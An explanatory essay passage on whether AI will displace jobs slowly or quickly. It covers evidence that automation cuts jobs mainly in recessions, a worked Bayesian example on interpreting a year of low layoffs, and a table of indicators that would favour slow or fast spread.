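Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that past automation eliminated routine jobs mostly during recessions, so low layoffs in 2026 may be weaker evidence of a slow transition than they seem. Lichtenberg reports that Briggs also found that a productivity gain from technology raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more when unemployment was already rising than at other times.

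One explanation is that recessions give firms a reason to restructure. While sales are growing, a manager can avoid the expense and unpleasantness of dismissing people. The political writer Richard Hanania, quoted by Lichtenberg, suggests that managers also keep staff because they want people to boss around, share the blame with, or rely on in office politics. A manager who has to cut costs by a tenth can keep fewer people for these reasons.

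So a year without layoffs should change a forecaster's mind only a little. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to large displacement over the next decade. If displacement happens mainly in recessions, a year of growth without layoffs might be 80% likely if large displacement is coming and 95% likely if it isn't. Seeing such a year lowers the probability of large displacement from 50% to about 46%. If displacement happens steadily instead, such a year might be only 20% likely if large displacement is coming, and seeing one would lower the probability to about 17%.

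The recession pattern is based on only four episodes. One was the pandemic, and Chinese competition was eliminating American factory jobs during two of the others. AI may also follow a different pattern, because the Stanford payroll study found reduced hiring of young people in exposed occupations while the economy was still growing. Goldman Sachs forecasts growth of 2.4% and no recession in 2027, so it may be some time before the pattern can be tested.

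### Observations that would favour each side

| What to watch | Would favour slow spread | Would favour fast spread |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours in which Americans use generative AI | About 10% in 2030, the economists' median forecast | 24% or more in 2030, their forecast if AI progress is rapid |
| Freelance projects | AI succeeds more often, but clients still pay people to check and finish the work | Clients buy most finished projects directly from AI |
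| New firms built around AI | Established firms keep their customers | New firms take many of those customers with far fewer staff |
| Legal responsibility | Doctors and officials must still approve each decision | Laws let AI decide routine cases alone, and insurers cover it |
| The next recession | Office hiring recovers along with output | Output recovers, but exposed office jobs do not |

Comparing new firms with established rivals may show whether habit and politics are the main obstacle to AI's spread before the next recession does. New firms have no old systems to replace and no staff to dismiss, so if they still need nearly as many people as their rivals, the main obstacle must be something else.

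Further records on capability tests would not settle the matter, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly.
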